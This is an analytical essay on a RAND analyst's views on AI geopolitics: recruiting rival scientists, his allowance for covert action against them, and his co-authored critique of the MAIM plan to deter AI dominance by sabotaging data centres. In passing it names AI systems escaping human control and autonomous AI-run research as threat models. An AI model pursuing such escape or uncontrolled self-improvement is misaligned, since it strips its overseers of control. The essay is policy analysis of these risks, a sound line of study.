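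### A rival's scientists

Rehman's last proposal is to weaken an adversary's talent pool, mostly by recruiting from it, and he would like to revive some of the "competitive ruthlessness" of Operation Paperclip. More than 100,000 information technology specialists left Russia soon after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Biden administration proposed easing visa rules for Russians with advanced technical degrees, but most of the emigrants settled in Central Asia or countries such as Georgia and Armenia, largely because the United States and Europe wouldn't give them visas. Russia then drew many back with cheap mortgages and draft exemptions. Rehman sees this as a missed opportunity. He would also let a small number of especially valuable scientists bring their extended families, so that a foreign government couldn't threaten relatives left behind.

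The Russian case supports his argument better than Paperclip does. The German scientists came from a defeated and occupied country and had few alternatives, whereas a leading AI researcher in China can have a good career at home. Russia's emigrants had already decided to leave, and the United States only had to admit them.

At the end of the essay, he goes further and writes that if a rival were clearly ahead in developing AGI, American officials might reluctantly have to reconsider covert methods from their country's past, from Paperclip to the wartime plot against Heisenberg. In December 1944 the American intelligence officer Moe Berg attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich, with orders to kill him if he indicated that Germany's nuclear programme was succeeding. Heisenberg gave no sign of this, and Berg let him live. Rehman also mentions the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists, which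 he attributes to Israel, but doesn't assess how much they delayed Iran's work. He calls the ethics of such action "miasmic". He quotes a scholarly argument that scientists who help to make weapons may in some cases be morally liable to harm, and notes that civilian and military AI are becoming harder to tell apart.

The plot against Heisenberg is a reason to doubt the method. American intelligence considered killing a man whose programme posed no nuclear threat, and his survival depended on how one officer interpreted a lecture and a conversation. A government today would need much better evidence that a rival was "clearly" ahead, and companies and states try to keep the relevant research secret.

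Rehman also warns that China might abduct or harm AI scientists in the United States if it feared losing the race, and he wants the US government to identify and protect the most important ones. But American action against foreign scientists would make it easier for others to justify such attacks, and the United States has a strong interest in keeping researchers safe because it depends on attracting them from abroad.

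In October 2025 he pointed his Bluesky followers to a declassified policy paper from 1964 in which American officials considered preventive strikes on China's nuclear programme and argued against them. China tested its first bomb a few months after the paper was written.

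## What did he and his colleagues object to in the plan to deter AI dominance by sabotage?

On 13 March 2025, two months after the talent essay, Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. It responded to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had just argued that states racing to build advanced AI could keep the peace by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Rehman and his colleagues thought the threat would be hard to carry out, unlikely to work and dangerous to rely on.

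### MAD and MAIM

Hendrycks and his co-authors base the plan on a prediction that states will act early to stop any rival from becoming the only one with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond to them, and might even find a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. Its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. To prevent this, they might begin with covert operations that spoil training runs and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. If every government expected such sabotage, none would dare to try for dominance. The three call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It is the central part of a wider strategy that also includes controlling the spread of advanced chips and keeping up in AI development.

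The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Under MAD, a state threatens to devastate its enemy's country, but only in retaliation for a nuclear attack. That threat is believable because enough weapons would survive the attack to carry it out. Under MAIM, a state threatens the much lesser harm of wrecking a rival's AI project, but it would act before the rival had attacked anyone. This threat is believable only if AI projects are easy to damage and hard to protect.

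In a later essay of his own, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his view, the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal means of enforcement. He still calls the idea "compelling" and credits it with starting a necessary debate.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept much of this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to Rehman and several other critics. Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, and Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, the magazine that published the reply that September. They say the parallel with MAD was meant as a teaching aid, and that MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They also say MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on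 a system of verification.

This is a fair answer to critics who fault MAIM for not meeting every condition of MAD. But it also means that the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would be stable, and Iran is not an encouraging precedent to use instead. Five months after the reply appeared, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. China is far stronger and might be handled more carefully, but the Iranian case gives little reason to think that repeated preemption leads to a stable balance.

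### Could a state carry out the threat?

According to Mazarr's summary of the RAND commentary, Rehman and his two colleagues thought the basic threat wasn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is easy to disrupt now. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its AI development.

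The plan's defenders make the stronger case about a first attack. A saboteur doesn't need to destroy hundreds of sites if the most advanced training run depends on a few of them, and may not need to destroy anything if it can corrupt the run from inside. Rehman and his RAND colleagues are more persuasive about what would happen next. A rival that had lost one training run would guard the next one better and spread its computers over more places. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that discusses a similar "Threat of Sabotage" regime, lists whether states could keep repeating such sabotage as an open question. If they couldn't, they would delay the rival and then face a more determined opponent.

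*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better protection could also make the remaining options more violent. If frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

The plan also requires a government to be willing to carry out sabotage. The research agenda on AI governance calls destroying data centres a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations and notes that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what is at stake, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

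Physical attacks on data centres now have a precedent. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers and what that does*, Murphy calls this the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres during a war. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, also judges it highly likely that the targeting was deliberate. An Iranian news agency later published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

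The strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are vulnerable, since fairly simple drones were enough to damage the buildings. They are much weaker evidence that a state would be willing to attack a rival's data centres to deter AI dominance. Iran was already at war, and the data centres it hit were in a small neighbouring country. A peacetime American attack on Chinese territory, or a Chinese attack on American territory, would risk a war between nuclear powers.

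### Knowing when to strike

The RAND authors doubted that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which an attack becomes necessary. Satellites can photograph the construction of a missile silo, but a new training method may leave no trace outside the company that invented it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan assumes.

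Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. Their plan at least includes remedies, such as checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They also propose a threshold, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves rather than assisting people. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation of AI on their own.

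Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months to years. They add that deterrence often works without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

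They are right that a vague threat can still deter, but their example involves an attack that the victim would notice at once. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a similar case. The United States leaves its response to an invasion of Taiwan ambiguous, but everybody would know an invasion had begun. MIRI's checklist for successful deterrence requires that the deterring state can monitor the red line and that the other side can't get what it wants without crossing it.

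An intelligence recursion is difficult on both counts. It would happen inside a rival's data centres, and the rival could keep a few human researchers involved and say the work wasn't fully autonomous. A government watching from abroad would struggle to tell 95% automation from 100%, though the difference might barely affect the speed of the research.

The threshold may also be in the wrong place. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy think tank IAPS, says that superintelligence has no discrete starting point and that the gap between the two countries is what matters. If China's systems stayed nearly as good as America's, China would probably remain a great power, whatever the American systems were called. A government would then have to estimate both its rival's progress and its own as they changed, and decide how large a gap it could accept. The RAND paper's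 objection is most convincing here, because a mistake in either estimate could lead to an unnecessary attack.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argued that even a believable threat might fail to deter a state. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they wrote that a state that halted its AI development would suffer essentially the same harm as one that was attacked, "loss of the program", so it might as well continue and hope to avoid attack.

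Simple arithmetic shows how strong this argument is. Suppose a state would gain V by winning the race and lose L by giving up its programme, and that sabotage would succeed with probability p. If the state would lose only its programme to sabotage, racing is worth (1 − p)V − pL on average, while stopping is worth −L. Racing is better whenever p is less than 1, so even a 95% chance of sabotage would not deter it.

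Sabotage changes the result only if it brings some further harm, C, such as wider retaliation or a war. Racing is then the worse choice only if pC is greater than (1 − p)(V + L). C must exceed a ninth of V + L if sabotage has a 90% chance of succeeding, and all of V + L if the chance is 50%. A government that expects superintelligence to decide its future will put V very high.

Hendrycks and Khoja have two good replies. First, states can attach the threat to an especially dangerous method, such as a recursion, and leave other AI development alone. A government that complied would then keep most of its programme and lose much less than L by stopping. Second, the threat can be useful even if the rival goes on. A rival that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on protection, which slows it down. If it ignores early warnings and hardens its data centres, it reveals its intentions.

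The narrower demand considerably weakens the RAND objection, provided that outsiders can tell whether a state has obeyed it. In their second reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that other states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", which seems to mean more severe attacks. These would supply the extra harm that deterrence needs, but they would also bring the escalation that the RAND authors feared. Sabotage mild enough to avoid escalation may not deter a state that thinks it is close to winning.

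Rehman and his RAND colleagues also noted that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could use it to prevent the attack. This gives both sides a reason to hurry and to hide their progress, and a worried rival a reason to strike early.

Part of MAIM's appeal is that it might lead to a negotiated slowdown. Wildeford explains the reasoning in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, though he doubts the conclusion. If China credibly threatened American data centres, the United States would have to choose between risking war and negotiating a slower pace for both countries, and it might prefer to negotiate because a war would be so harmful. *Against racing to AGI* also accepts that deterrence could prevent a race, but lists military escalation among its drawbacks.

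### Self-defence and false alarms

Rehman and his co-authors called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja, who name Rehman in their reply, say this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance, and that sabotage can be a proportionate way for its rivals to preserve a balance of power.

The RAND phrase is accurate but doesn't settle much, because all deterrence is coercive, including nuclear deterrence, and a government may coerce another for good reasons. The self-defence argument would be persuasive if a rival were plainly about to take control of the world. In practice, the attacker would be judging its own case on incomplete evidence. American companies already say they hope to automate AI research, which they present as a way to speed up science. A Chinese official could read the same statements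 as a bid for dominance. Both governments could sincerely believe they were acting in self-defence.

The three RAND authors worried most about what living under the plan would be like from day to day. Each side would study the other's AI projects with an intensity "verging on paranoia", a phrase Mazarr quotes from the commentary, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. They argue that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. They think a recognised ladder of responses, with talks about where the red lines are, would be safer than leaving each government to improvise.

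Whether MAIM makes things better or worse therefore depends on what governments would do without it. Mazarr writes that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking in these terms. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese official opinion suggest that experts there expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, publicly adopting MAIM could create the fear it is supposed to manage. If governments are already preparing to sabotage one another, Hendrycks and Khoja have a good case for agreeing on some rules. They mostly infer such preparations from what intelligence agencies and cyber commands exist to do. That is reasonable, but planning an attack is very different from deciding to carry it out.

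Inspections would make false alarms less likely, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that states won't accept inspections without pressure, and they rely on the threat of sabotage to provide it. The most dangerous period would therefore come at the beginning, when the threat was in force but inspections had not yet started. On this point the RAND critique is stronger than their argument, even if one accepts that an AI race is dangerous in any case.

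### What his co-authors proposed instead

Mazarr and Mueller have since developed alternatives. Rehman did not write either of them, so they are not evidence of his own views.

Mazarr calls his proposal "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also watch foreign AI programmes closely and keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, which includes dispersing and protecting data centres, strengthening cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and preparing society to keep working through disruptions.

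Mazarr bases this on a different forecast, in which superintelligence comes through many small steps and advances unevenly. An AI might make a scientific discovery quickly, but people would still have to validate it and turn it into a product, which could take years. If he is right, no single moment would give one country absolute power. He is more worried about a series of separate emergencies, such as a new pathogen or an AI system that escapes control, and bombing another country's data centres would do little about most of them.

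Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reach a similar position from nuclear history. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid a disaster whatever course AI development takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

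Both proposals would protect the targets that must stay exposed for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, whereas Mazarr and Mueller think protection adds stability. If progress is gradual, protection is the safer choice, because neither side can gain much from a surprise attack and neither has to hurry. If one country can suddenly pull far ahead, protected data centres would make it harder to stop that country. Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold could change his assessment. Resilience alone also would not slow a project whose owners are losing control of it, the danger that MAIM handles best in theory.

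### A last resort and a standing policy

Rehman's part in the RAND critique is hard to reconcile with the end of his January essay, where he allowed for covert action against a rival that was clearly ahead, perhaps even against its scientists. In March, he and his colleagues warned against a plan whose milder forms would damage only computers.

One can still consistently think that a state may have to resort to sabotage in desperate circumstances and that it would be reckless to make sabotage a standing policy. MAIM works by announcing in advance that a bid for dominance will bring an attack. That threat affects both countries every day, even if nobody carries it out, and because it is mutual, it exposes American data centres as much as Chinese ones. A government that reserves covert action for an extreme emergency doesn't have to put its rival on constant alert. It can also wait for better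 evidence and may decide to do nothing.

The distinction does not remove the problem of evidence, because an official would need the same intelligence that the RAND authors considered too poor to justify an attack to decide that China was "clearly" ahead. A threat also can't deter the other side if it is kept secret. Once an analyst at a prominent research organisation has described a last resort in print, it is no longer entirely private, and Chinese readers could reasonably take it as a sign of what the United States might do if it fell behind.

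The January passage is harder to defend than much of what Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, because its targets are scientists. Developers lose money and time when a training run is corrupted, but they can start again. Any objection to sabotaging a data centre because of possible false alarms applies more strongly to killing a scientist. Rehman wrote that Israeli officials considered killing Iran's nuclear scientists morally defensible, but he did not endorse the practice for AI.

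Rehman does not appear to have explained in print how the two positions fit together. He wrote the essay alone and the commentary with two colleagues, so the commentary may reflect a compromise, or he may have changed his mind in the two months between them. The question seems to have still interested him in October 2025, when he shared the 1964 paper on preventive strikes, but that doesn't show whether he would now rule out covert action against a leading rival, or what evidence he would require before allowing it.
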